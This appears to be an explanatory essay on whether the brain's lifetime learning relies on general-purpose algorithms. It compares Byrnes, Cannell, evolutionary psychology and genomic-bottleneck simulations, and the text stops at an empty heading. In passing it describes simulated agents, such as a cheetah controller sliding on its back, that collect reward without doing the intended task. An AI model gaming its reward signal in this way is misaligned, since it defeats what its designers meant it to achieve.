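# Do General-Purpose Learning Algorithms in the Human Brain Explain Lifetime Adaptive Behaviour?

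## What it means to say that human learning is general-purpose

Humans can do little for themselves at birth and acquire most of their useful behaviour later, including skills such as reading and arithmetic that are too recent to have evolved by natural selection. One explanation is that much of the brain runs a few highly general learning algorithms. These are rules for changing a system through experience, and they work across many kinds of input and task. Rival explanations give evolution a larger role. One holds that natural selection equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms, and another that it supplied strong prior knowledge that learning only completes. Neuroscientists and psychologists have argued over these explanations for decades, and have often misunderstood each other because they use the same words for different claims.

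Learning to count is one example. Young children can often recite "one, two, three, four, five" without knowing what the words mean. Psychologists test whether children know the meanings with a task called Give-a-Number. In the version that *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* (2026) describes, an experimenter sets out ten rubber ducks and asks the child to put one on a plate, then two, then three, returning to a smaller number after a mistake. At first a child can give one duck but gets larger requests wrong. Some months later she can also give two, and after several more months three. Then, according to *The Development of Subitizing in Bilingual Children* (2026), she starts to use the counting routine she learned much earlier to produce larger sets. She has grasped the cardinal principle, that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. These steps may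 be less sharp than they sound, since children show partial knowledge of the next number word before they can use it reliably, according to *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* (2026).

On any account, a child about to learn to count already has a memorised list of words, a visual system that picks out ducks as separate objects, a rough sense of more and less, and some wish to do what the adult asks. The disagreement is over where these came from. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), two founders of evolutionary psychology, list "number" and "object" in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* among the concepts they believe natural selection built into the mind. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, instead treats visual counting as a simple mental program that the brain assembles by learning to pass information between general-purpose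 areas. The counting studies are compatible with both views. *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System Acuity in Preschoolers* links learning to count with a sharper sense of rough quantity, but an evolved sense of quantity might have helped the child to count, or learning to count might have sharpened that sense.

### The parts of the brain

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. Neurons influence one another across junctions called synapses, and a typical neuron has more than a thousand. At the level of cells, much of what neuroscientists mean by learning is a lasting change in the strength of synapses.

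The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, takes part in perception, language, planning and voluntary movement. Most of it has six layers of cells and is called the neocortex. The hippocampus, an older and thinner part of the cortex, is important for memory and navigation. Beneath the cortex lies the striatum, which helps to select actions and to learn from reward. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contributes to the timing and coordination of movement. It makes up only about a tenth of the adult brain's volume but holds more than half of its neurons, most of them tiny.

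Below these structures are the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates hunger, thirst, sex and aggression, among other things. The brainstem has its own circuits for vision and movement. In mice, one brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the animal run. An animal can therefore see a threat and flee from it without using the cortex. This means that a useful reaction in a newborn is not by itself evidence of what the cortex can do.

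### Three questions that often run together

A person can answer any one of three questions without committing to an answer on the others: how much useful behaviour an organism learns within its lifetime, how general its learning rule is, and whether the same rule operates throughout the brain.

People could learn nearly everything they do and still have no general-purpose learner, if each skill had its own learning mechanism. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, hold that people acquire language, food aversions and the fear of snakes through three different learning mechanisms. A mechanism that works on only one kind of problem is called domain-specific, and one that works on many is called domain-general.

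How much the cortex learns is a separate question from whether all of it learns in the same way. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes points out that 50,000 patches of cortex could run 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms and each could still start out useless and improve only through experience. He doubts that the algorithms differ like this and favours cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same one. Those who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" think the cortex has a common learning rule, but that evolution has set its connections to do something useful from the outset. Byrnes finds it hard to see how a uniform cortex could perform such different adult functions unless it had learned them, but combining a common learning rule with useful innate connections is at least coherent.

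No learner is general without limit. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say the next number is 10, yet a polynomial with five adjustable terms can pass through all four points and then go on to 42, or to any other number. People choose 10 because they prefer simple curves. Such a preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some patterns over others when several fit the data. An evolved prior is knowledge or expectation about the world that genes build into a learner before it has any experience. A preference for simple curves would help with almost any problem, while an expectation of faces helps with very few. Every party to the dispute accepts that the brain has inductive biases, but they disagree over how many there are and how specific they are.

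The word "learning" is also ambiguous. In work on artificial neural networks, as Zador observes, it covers any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in the network's connections, while in the study of animals it covers only what an individual gets from its own experience. Evolution also extracts regularities, over generations, and passes them on in the genome. Training a network may therefore correspond to an animal's evolution and lifetime taken together, so the length of that training is a poor guide to how much a child must learn. The dispute about the brain concerns learning in the animal sense.

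### Four positions

Cannell takes the most sweeping view. His universal learning machine starts with a prior over possible models of the world, an initial utility function (a built-in measure of how well things are going) and a learning procedure that keeps rewriting the machine's internal program to improve on that measure. He hypothesises that in the brain "all significant mental algorithms are learned". On this view, evolution contributes the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, which Cannell compares to a computer's operating system. For example, infants start with basic taste detectors and a very simple scale of good and bad flavours. Feedback from digestion and general health then refines the scale, and some of them eventually come to enjoy coffee and beer. Cannell says that 99.999% of the information in the adult mind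 is learned, though this figure is better read as emphasis than as a measurement.

Cannell says his hypothesis differs from the rival view in how much problem-specific information it attributes to the genome and how much to learning. He grants that a practical learner needs good priors, and that any innate ability could be built into the learner as a prior. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a single innate ability, unless someone first specifies how large the prior may be. Cannell proposes testing whether learning within a lifetime can by itself produce complex specialised circuits, which would support the universal learner, or can only make local adjustments, which would mean the complexity came from evolution. He therefore gives much weight to ferrets whose visual input was surgically redirected to the hearing cortex, and to blind people who navigate by echoes. He does not accept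 errors of reasoning as evidence against his hypothesis, because a learner's experience and machinery limit how rational it can be.

Cannell gives an overall proportion, whereas Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it implies about the safety of future AI, proposes that specific regions learn from scratch, namely the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. A region learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the organism than chance, and become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. Byrnes's favourite comparison is with memory. The ability to recall events is valuable, but only once there are events to recall, and he regards the whole cortex as an elaborate memory system in this sense. The brainstem and hypothalamus do not learn from scratch, and are active and useful from birth. He defines the regions broadly, so that the cortex includes the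 hippocampus, and both cortex and striatum include parts of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Cortex and striatum then make up about 80% of brain volume and the cerebellum about 10%. He puts the total at over 90%, down from 96% in the first version of the essay, because he no longer counts the thalamus (a relay station for signals to the cortex) and a region called the pallidum as learning from scratch.

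Birth is only an approximate starting point, since a fetus may already learn from sounds and from its own movements. Byrnes also expects minor exceptions to his map. His confidence rests mostly on having used the hypothesis for years to explain facts of neuroscience and psychology without reaching a dead end. That gives him a reason to continue, but other people cannot easily weigh his experience. A reader who commented on the essay raised the more basic problem of deciding when a brain counts as "initialised". Neurons migrate, connect and die off over a long period in which signals already flow, so setting up the system and refining it overlap. Byrnes replied with a different test, which asks whether computer code that did the same useful things as the neocortex, for the same reasons, would look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. This test preserves the concept but makes it harder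 to check in living tissue.

Both men oppose evolved modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for one kind of problem. Cosmides and Tooby restrict these problems to "adaptive problems", which recurred throughout the history of the species and affected how many offspring its members left. Adaptive problems include avoiding disease and choosing a mate, but not algebra. Each mechanism comes with what they call a crib sheet, which contains information about its domain, for instance that solid objects do not pass through one another. Tooby and Cosmides name twenty candidate concepts, including snake, cheater, kin and noun, and suggest that there may be thousands more. They argue that a learner without such help would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

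Cosmides and Tooby accept that people learn. When students ask whether instinct or learning caused some behaviour, they recommend asking instead "which instincts caused the learning?" Evolved traits can also appear after birth, as teeth and beards do, without being learned. On this view, mathematics and driving are by-products, much as surfing is a by-product of the sense of balance that walking on two legs required. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who shares their outlook, describes human intelligence in *The cognitive niche* (2010) as an adaptation to a way of life that depends on knowledge and cooperation. To explain abstract thought, he proposes that a capacity for metaphor lets people combine faculties that evolved for handling objects and dealing with one another, and apply them to abstract subjects. That capacity itself looks fairly general, so Pinker's modular view of the mind is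 closer to the general-learning view than the slogans on either side suggest, although the faculties that metaphor draws on are still specialised.

Tooby and Cosmides criticize the idea of a mind whose learning mechanisms are general-purpose, free of content and "equipotential", or equally ready to learn anything. Byrnes does not defend such a mind, because he thinks evolution built many specific drives and reactions into the brainstem and hypothalamus. These could include many of the motives that evolutionary psychologists list. He does reject the idea that the cortex contains concepts such as "snake" or "noun" before any learning. Their disagreement is therefore partly about where in the brain innate content is found, and anatomy and neural recordings can provide evidence on that question in a way they could not for a general debate about nature and nurture.

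Some researchers take a position between these camps and think that evolution gives a capable learner strong priors. Zador, a neuroscientist, uses the rat's sense of place as a model. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, and a map made of such cells appears when a young pup first explores the open space outside its nest. The pup has an innate tendency to form maps but learns what each one contains. Zador thinks that faces work similarly, with innate circuitry providing a scaffold that experience fills with particular people, and he suspects the same of language. The genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain, so what we inherit must be compact wiring rules. Zador leans well towards the innate side for animals in general and rejects the idea that the brain has a general-purpose algorithm "ready to learn anything", though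 he calls humans an outlier for the time they spend learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of neuroscience for AI researchers, gives the mildest version of the compromise, in which the genome encodes both innate priors and learning mechanisms.

Much of this middle view comes from two psychologists, Joshua Tenenbaum and Elizabeth Spelke. Tenenbaum models children as learners who generalise from a few examples because they start with structured expectations about what kinds of explanation are likely. Spelke argues that infants have a few core systems, for objects, agents, number and space, on which later learning builds. The view is not sharply separated from modularity. Cosmides and Tooby cite Spelke's research in support of their crib sheets, and Byrnes counts Tenenbaum among his opponents in the modular camp. Byrnes also complains that Zador discusses innateness for the brain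 as a whole and never considers that cortex and brainstem might differ completely in this respect. The distinction matters for faces, because Zador places part of the innate scaffold in a face-selective area of the cortex. Byrnes thinks any preference for faces that precedes learning must come from below the cortex, and that the cortical area must acquire its specialisation later.

### Why learning from scratch is neither a blank slate nor plasticity

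On Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch would not be a "blank slate", because it would hold a good deal of innate information: the rules for changing its connections, the rules for turning its current state into output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed at which each region learns. Some settings may change with age, which would produce sensitive periods, when experience shapes a circuit more strongly than it does later. The convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, shows that a system can combine built-in structure with learning from scratch. Its wiring favours patterns among neighbouring points of an image and treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, which is a strong and well-chosen inductive bias. But its connection strengths start at random, and it recognises nothing until training has adjusted them.

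Learning from scratch also differs from learning from one's surroundings. Byrnes illustrates this with a hypothetical bird, partly inspired by real songbirds, whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The young bird sings at random, the brainstem scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm elsewhere in the brain keeps whatever raises the score, until the bird sings the song of its species. The bird learns every movement by trial and error, but the song is still innate in the sense that matters to an evolutionary biologist, because the standard comes from the genes and no other bird has to teach it. If the argument holds, a behaviour found in every member of a species may still come from a general learning algorithm guided by an innate standard, so universality alone is weak evidence for a specialised module.

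Plasticity is a much wider term that covers any lasting change in the brain triggered by particular conditions, and many such changes have little to do with a learning algorithm. Byrnes's chief example is a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that in effect counts the fights a mouse has won and makes it more aggressive as the count rises. *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP* (Stagkourakis et al., 2020) reports the underlying experiment. Male mice that won a series of fights over several days became more aggressive, and the synapses from one particular area onto a group of hypothalamic neurons grew stronger. Using light to strengthen those synapses increased the effect of winning, and weakening them reduced it. About a quarter of the mice did not respond to winning. These mice had lower testosterone, and a dose of the hormone restored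 the changes in both synapses and behaviour.

The fight counter changes with experience, but it can learn only one thing. Byrnes uses two criteria to distinguish such circuits from learning algorithms. The first is how many quantities experience adjusts, perhaps only one in the fight counter, compared with thousands or millions in a learning algorithm. The second is whether a larger version would work better. A bigger cortex might well learn more, but it is hard to say what a bigger fight counter would be. Byrnes accepts that intermediate cases could exist, but says that in practice every example he meets falls clearly on one side.

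At least one finding from the hypothalamus fits Byrnes's division less neatly. *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex* reports recordings from groups of neurons in male mice as they met other mice. In experienced males, different groups responded to males and to females. In inexperienced adult males the two groups overlapped, and they separated only as the animals gained social and sexual experience. Thirty minutes of sexual experience with a female was enough to promote the separation, and to induce attacks a day later. So a whole population of cells reorganises in a region that Byrnes assigns to the innate side. His division can survive this if a simple signal from elsewhere drives the change, or if only a few quantities are being adjusted. Still, the claim that the hypothalamus does not learn from scratch has to be tested circuit by circuit.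 The finding does not support a single general algorithm either, because these neurons learn only one social distinction.

### What each position predicts

The positions make different predictions for four kinds of case, but the differences are not entirely clear-cut. A useful response in a newborn counts against Byrnes only if the cortex, striatum or cerebellum produces it and the baby did not learn it in the womb. An ability that first appears at the age of three does not count against Cosmides and Tooby, because evolved traits can appear well after birth, as teeth do. Specialised areas in the adult brain are compatible with all four positions, because a general learner may well divide its work among regions as it learns. The table lists what each view most naturally predicts, though its proponents have not committed themselves to every entry.

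| Position | Newborns | Senses rerouted to another area | Brain injury | Skills evolution never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal learning machine** | Simple drives and crude sensory and motor routines; everything complex comes later | The area takes on the work of its new input, with shortfalls due to imperfect wiring | Other tissue can relearn the lost function, given time and training | Learned in the same way as any other skill; training sets the limit |
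| **Cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch** | Useful behaviour comes from brainstem and hypothalamus, or from learning in the womb | The area learns the new task, within limits set by its innate wiring and settings | Cortical functions can recover elsewhere, above all early in life; brainstem and hypothalamic functions mostly cannot | Learned by the same algorithms as older skills, with evolved drives supplying the motive |
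| **Evolved modularity** | Some specialised responses are present; others mature later on their own schedule | The area keeps its original specialisation, and does the new task poorly or not at all | Selective and lasting loss of one ability while others survive | Possible as by-products of older mechanisms, usually with effort and instruction |
| **Strong priors plus learning** | Early preferences and rough scaffolds, some of them in the cortex, which experience fills quickly | Partial takeover, better where the new input resembles the old | Good recovery where general learning suffices, incomplete where the scaffold is gone | Easy where the skill suits an existing bias, slow where it does not |

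## Theoretical limits on what genes can specify and what a learner can do without built-in knowledge

Evolution shapes a newborn's brain almost entirely through the genome, so the size of the genome limits how much of the mind can be innate. DNA is a chain of base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so holds 2 bits of information. The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium reported 3.055 billion base pairs in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which covers every chromosome except the Y. Adding the Y gives about 3.1 billion pairs, which is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Each person carries two copies of the genome, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

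A full list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Zador estimates its length for a brain with 10¹¹ neurons and a thousand synapses per neuron. An address that identifies one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10¹⁴ synapses would take 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. This comparison assumes that every base pair helps to wire the brain, so the true gap is probably wider. De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, uses 64-bit addresses and arrives at 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Even if each neuron connected only to cells among its 100,000 nearest neighbours, which would shorten an address to 17 bits, the list would still be some 270,000 times what the genome can hold.

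A genome could list every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds some 200 million, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's and is about average for a mammal. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as the human one, but even a genome of that length would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections in a human brain.

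Human genes therefore cannot list the brain's connections, but they can build useful circuits, because a short rule can wire any number of neurons. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to a generative model, a compressed description from which development produces an organism, much as some neural networks produce an image from a short code. Animals show that such descriptions can specify behaviour. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a foal walks within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

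Learning also need not supply everything the genes leave out. De Domenico notes that random events in development also affect the wiring, and that many of the details may not matter. Some circuits may work well with largely random connections, as theorists have proposed for the granule cells of the cerebellum. The genome's limited size does not count against evolved modularity either. If 2,000 specialised mechanisms shared the genome equally, each would have nearly 400 kilobytes. The genome must also specify the rest of the body, but a compact recipe for a mechanism might need much less than 400 kilobytes.

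### Zador's critique of pure learning

Zador uses the capacity argument in a wider case against the idea that animals learn most of what they do. He starts with how much data artificial networks need, citing one that trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about images. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need about four months to collect as many answers. Children must therefore learn mostly in some other way, and many AI researchers have suggested unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in raw experience without labels. Zador grants that no known principle rules out a sufficiently powerful unsupervised algorithm, but he objects that many animals have too little time for any algorithm, since they function well within their first 100,000 seconds of life (a little over a day).

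He adds an evolutionary argument. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If their adult abilities are equal, the first species will win, because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues, among them Zador, put this into a formula:

p(t+1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

Here p(t) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time t, c(t) is the share of occasions on which it behaves correctly, and α sets how much mistakes reduce survival. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 98% of the time has a 0.2% chance of dying at each step, and one that is right half the time has a 5% chance. In the simulation, animals with high innate ability replaced the pure learners within several dozen generations.

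The result depends on the assumption that both kinds of animal end up equally able. Zador accepts that evolution can favour learning where it leads to better adult performance, for instance when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eater might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Parental care also makes early mistakes less harmful, and Shuvaev and colleagues say their model does not explain why young mammals stay helpless for so long. The argument is therefore strongest for spiders and foals, and much weaker for human infants. It also concerns whole animals rather than the cortex in particular, and a foal may be able to walk without help from its cortex.

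### Passing a network through a small genome

Genes may hold only compact rules. Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks to test whether such rules can specify a network that performs a specific task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The larger one, the p-network (for phenotype), performs the task. The smaller one, the g-network (for genome), generates the p-network's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which loosely represents the molecules on its surface. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

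The procedure starts with a p-network whose connections are random. The researchers train it briefly on the task, in the case of digits with 10,000 images. They then train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new connection strengths from the labels. Because the g-network is so small, it cannot memorise them all and has to find regularities. Next it generates a complete set of connections, and these become the starting point for the next generation of the p-network. After 500 rounds, the researchers generate a p-network and test it on images that neither network has met, without any further training. Formally, they want a genome G that makes this quantity as small as possible:

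J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the error of the new p-network before it learns anything, H is the complexity of the genome, and γ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. In practice, they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced E₀.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network | Score of a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% | 10% |
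| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% | 10% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% | 10% |

The 322-fold compression of the digit network generated its 636,010 parameters from 1,973 numbers. Shuffling the generated connections reduced performance to chance, so the ability depended on the pattern of connections and not just their typical strengths. The method also worked for two video games. In one, BeamRider, a network generated from a genome about 3,500 times smaller than itself played, from its first game, almost as well as a trained network.

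These ratios are far below the 600,000-fold gap in the human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks should allow greater compression, because labels need only log₂N binary digits to distinguish N neurons, so the smallest possible g-network grows very slowly as the p-network grows. However, this is only a lower limit on genome size, and a network generated from a genome that small might not do anything useful. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how the method scales. The network in that study had to keep track of ever longer strings of binary digits, and it grew by adding copies of one small module. The number of trainable values stayed nearly constant as the task became harder when a g-network generated the connections between modules, but rose with every added module when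 the researchers trained those connections directly. These modules are copies of a single circuit, so they are modular in a different sense from Cosmides and Tooby's. A genome that saves space by specifying one circuit and repeating it fits a uniform cortex at least as well as a collection of specialised mechanisms.

A small genome also affected what the networks could transfer to new tasks. A g-network evolved on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. For a g-network evolved on colour photographs, the effect depended on which layers were transferred. With only the first layer taken from the g-network, a network learning to read house numbers reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 when the researchers copied that layer directly from a trained network. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights.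 The early layers apparently held features useful for many kinds of image, while the late ones held features specific to the original photographs.

In a third test, the network controlled a simulated cheetah and earned reward for running fast with little force. Randomly initialised networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs. Networks that started from a compressed genome ran normally, and they adapted much faster than networks copied without compression when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. The compression was only 4.9-fold, but the result suggests that a compressed genome can favour solutions that keep working when conditions change.

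Unlike nature, the method writes what the p-network learns in its lifetime into the next generation's genome. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired traits. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the overall effect resembles Darwinian evolution. Earlier work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) gives them some support. As *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) recounts, Stöckl and colleagues applied an evolutionary search to the connection probabilities between cell types and obtained networks with innate control of movement, although the genome did not fix any single connection.

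### Evolving the ability to learn

On the colour photographs, compressed networks started with a higher score than random networks but did not learn faster, although Shuvaev and colleagues had expected both. They improved along the same curve as a random network that had already reached their starting score.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, obtained the opposite result by changing the measure of success. In their simulation, the genome is a network's starting connections. Each network learns the task for a while before the researchers score its performance. They then make small random changes to the best performers' starting connections to produce the next generation. Networks don't inherit what their ancestors learned, so learning affects evolution only by influencing which networks reproduce. Biologists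 call this the Baldwin effect.

One task was to learn facts about living things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. An unevolved network needed 1,597 rounds of training to reach the required accuracy, while a network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, however, the evolved networks did no better than unevolved ones. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, untrained evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of about 5 time steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with about 7 for unevolved ones. The evolved networks' movements still matched those of successful networks more often than chance would predict, so evolution had left some trace of a strategy that did not yet work.

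A network meets Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch if it does no better than an untrained one at first and becomes useful only through its own experience, even if thousands of generations of selection have prepared it to learn. Fast learning in an infant is therefore poor evidence that the infant already has useful knowledge. But the simulation does not show that evolution produces a general learner. The networks evolved and learned on the same small task, and Midler and Pan Vazquez did not report whether the networks would learn a different task any faster. The networks' genome also specified every connection, which the human genome cannot do.

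### No free lunch

A separate argument against general learners is mathematical. Suppose someone has seen nine binary digits, 010101010, and has to predict the tenth. Only two of the 1,024 possible ten-digit sequences begin this way, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. If all sequences are equally likely, the regular pattern provides no evidence about the tenth digit, and any method of guessing will be right half the time.

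David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. He showed that every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on examples it has not seen, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the data. A year later, he and William Macready proved the equivalent for search, where an algorithm looks for the best option by trying one after another. These results, known as the "no free lunch" theorems, mean that an algorithm loses as much relative to random guessing on some problems as it gains on others. Scientists normally compare several methods on data they have set aside and choose the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert points out that always choosing the worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

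Some researchers conclude from the no-free-lunch theorem that a capable mind must consist of specialised parts. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) reasons that because no inductive bias suits every problem, good biases must be problem-specific, and designers should therefore build problem-specific modules. The theorem does not support the last step. A set of modules, together with whatever chooses between them, is itself an algorithm, so it also does no better than chance over all possible problems. A module for faces, for example, would fail in a world where faces followed no pattern. If the theorem ruled out general learners, it would rule out modular minds too.

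Both can succeed because the actual world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when every problem in a set is equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which answer belongs to which input, in any problem in the set, always gives another problem in the set. Real problems rarely meet this condition. Shuffling the heights on a map of hills does not give a plausible landscape, because nearby points in a real landscape tend to have similar heights.

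In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) take this further and argue that very different real problems share the same kind of regularity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Nearly all possible data are incompressible, and at most one binary string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real-world data compress far more than that. If different problems do share this regularity, a learner that can represent many patterns but prefers simple ones should do well in many fields.

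They tested this with a convolutional network, whose bias towards patterns among neighbouring points suits images. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, arranged as pictures in which neighbouring points had no special relation, so this bias was wrong for the task. The network still predicted well, and its bias towards simple solutions accounted for nearly all of its success. They also found that the probability the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences fell exponentially as their complexity increased. Similar models with random connections favoured simple sequences even before training. A network's architecture can therefore provide a broad and useful bias without any knowledge of a particular subject.

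Wolpert had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not establish which algorithm suits them, and a preference for simplicity is another assumption about the world. An algorithm performs well only to the extent that it matches the problems it is applied to. Natural selection can explain why a brain matches its problems, since the ancestors of every living animal had to learn in this world. The theorem therefore implies that a general learner must have biases that fit its environment, but it does not specify how narrow those biases must be.

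George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) explain in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that more assumptions make learning faster but reduce the range of problems a learner can handle. They take the human brain as proof that some set of assumptions is specific enough for fast learning and broad enough for most of what people do. This is a persuasive answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but it cannot show how the brain works, because the same performance might come from one set of broad assumptions or from many narrow ones.

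Part of the remaining dispute is over the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human adaptation is general, and points out that even the best human chess players are poor by computer standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused the AI researcher Yann LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, in a public argument reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that no free lunch limits any finite system, but called brains "extremely general". A general-purpose learning algorithm in the brain would need only to be general, not universal, so it would have to cope with sight, language and movement but could be mediocre at chess.

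### Three arguments from evolutionary psychology

Tooby and Cosmides made their best-known case against general learners in a 1992 chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. Their argument concerns animals that have to survive while they learn, and it does not rely on the no free lunch theorems, which came later.

Tooby and Cosmides begin with combinatorial explosion. An animal that chooses one of 100 actions every minute has 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes and 10¹²⁰ after an hour. Very few of these would help it to survive or reproduce, so it could never find them by trying sequences at random. They conclude that evolved mechanisms must discard nearly all the options in advance. Linguists have made a related argument about the number of grammars that would fit what a child hears.

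Learners do not have to try every option, however. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the data needed to choose reliably among candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number, so squaring the number of candidates doubles the data. That result assumes a learner can test every candidate on the same examples, which an animal choosing its next move cannot do. But a learner can also improve step by step, keeping small changes that help. The digit network of Shuvaev and colleagues had 636,010 adjustable values, with too many possible settings to search, yet it went from random connections to 98% accuracy in about 20 passes through its training images. It was given the right answer for every image, whereas the simulated cheetah had only a reward to guide it and needed several thousand attempts. A child protected by its parents can survive thousands of bad attempts at walking or talking,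 but a foal among predators cannot. The explosion in options shows that a learner needs guidance, and that some animals need a great deal of it at birth, but not that the guidance has to consist of concepts such as "snake" or "kin".

They next argue that no general cue tells an animal whether it is succeeding. In evolution, success means leaving descendants, and an animal cannot observe how its actions affect the number of its descendants in time to learn from the result. What counts as success also varies by activity. Sharing food with one's own child helps spread one's genes, but giving the same food to a stranger usually does not. A general learner that needed a single measure of fitness would therefore have no feedback to learn from.

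The usual reply is that evolution supplies innate reward signals. An animal does not need to detect fitness if it has built-in reactions to things that affected its ancestors' fitness, such as food, pain, warmth and company. A general algorithm can then learn which actions lead to more of the good things and fewer of the bad ones. Zador notes that blood attracts sharks and the smell of fox urine repels rats. He offers these as evidence of innate behaviour, but they could also serve as reward signals. Byrnes's hypothetical songbird learns from an innate reward signal.

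Signals like these are only rough substitutes for fitness, and a learner may satisfy them in ways that defeat their purpose. The cheetah that slid along on its back earned about as much reward as one that ran, and people seek sweetness in drinks that contain no sugar. This fits Tooby and Cosmides's view that people carry out the mechanisms evolution gave them and do not try to maximise their number of descendants. Anyone who gives this reply also accepts much of their position, because a list of innate rewards is knowledge about particular domains. The learning algorithm stays general because that knowledge is built into the signals that train it.

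The last argument concerns facts that no individual could learn in one lifetime. Children of close relatives are more likely to have serious inherited diseases, but the harm appears only in the next generation and only in some families. A person would have to compare the children of many couples to notice it, by which time it would be too late to choose a different partner. Natural selection, however, has acted on these differences in children's health over thousands of generations. Tooby and Cosmides infer that the mind must contain the results of that selection.

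It need not contain them as beliefs. An innate aversion to sex with anyone who shared one's early childhood would prevent most inbreeding without any knowledge of genetics, and a general learner could treat that aversion like any other bad feeling. People can also learn from their culture what they could not discover alone, though most other animals cannot. The brain would still need a way to identify siblings for the aversion to work, but a fairly simple circuit below the cortex might do this by tracking who grew up together. Other items on Tooby and Cosmides's list are harder to explain this way. No smell or shape marks a cheater, so a circuit that rewarded detecting cheaters would probably have to rely on the cortex to work out who had broken a bargain. Explaining such reactions with innate rewards alone requires showing how a simple circuit could recognise what the cortex has learned.

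## Anatomical evidence on how alike cortical areas are and what is wired before birth

Long before anyone measured the genome, anatomists suspected that the cortex repeats one circuit many times. Santiago Ramón y Cajal mapped circuits in the retina, cerebellum and spinal cord. *Mapping the Matrix* (Douglas and Martin, 2007) recounts that he believed until the end of his life that the neocortex also consists of stereotyped circuits, though he never found the basic one.

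### Mountcastle's argument and the canonical microcircuit

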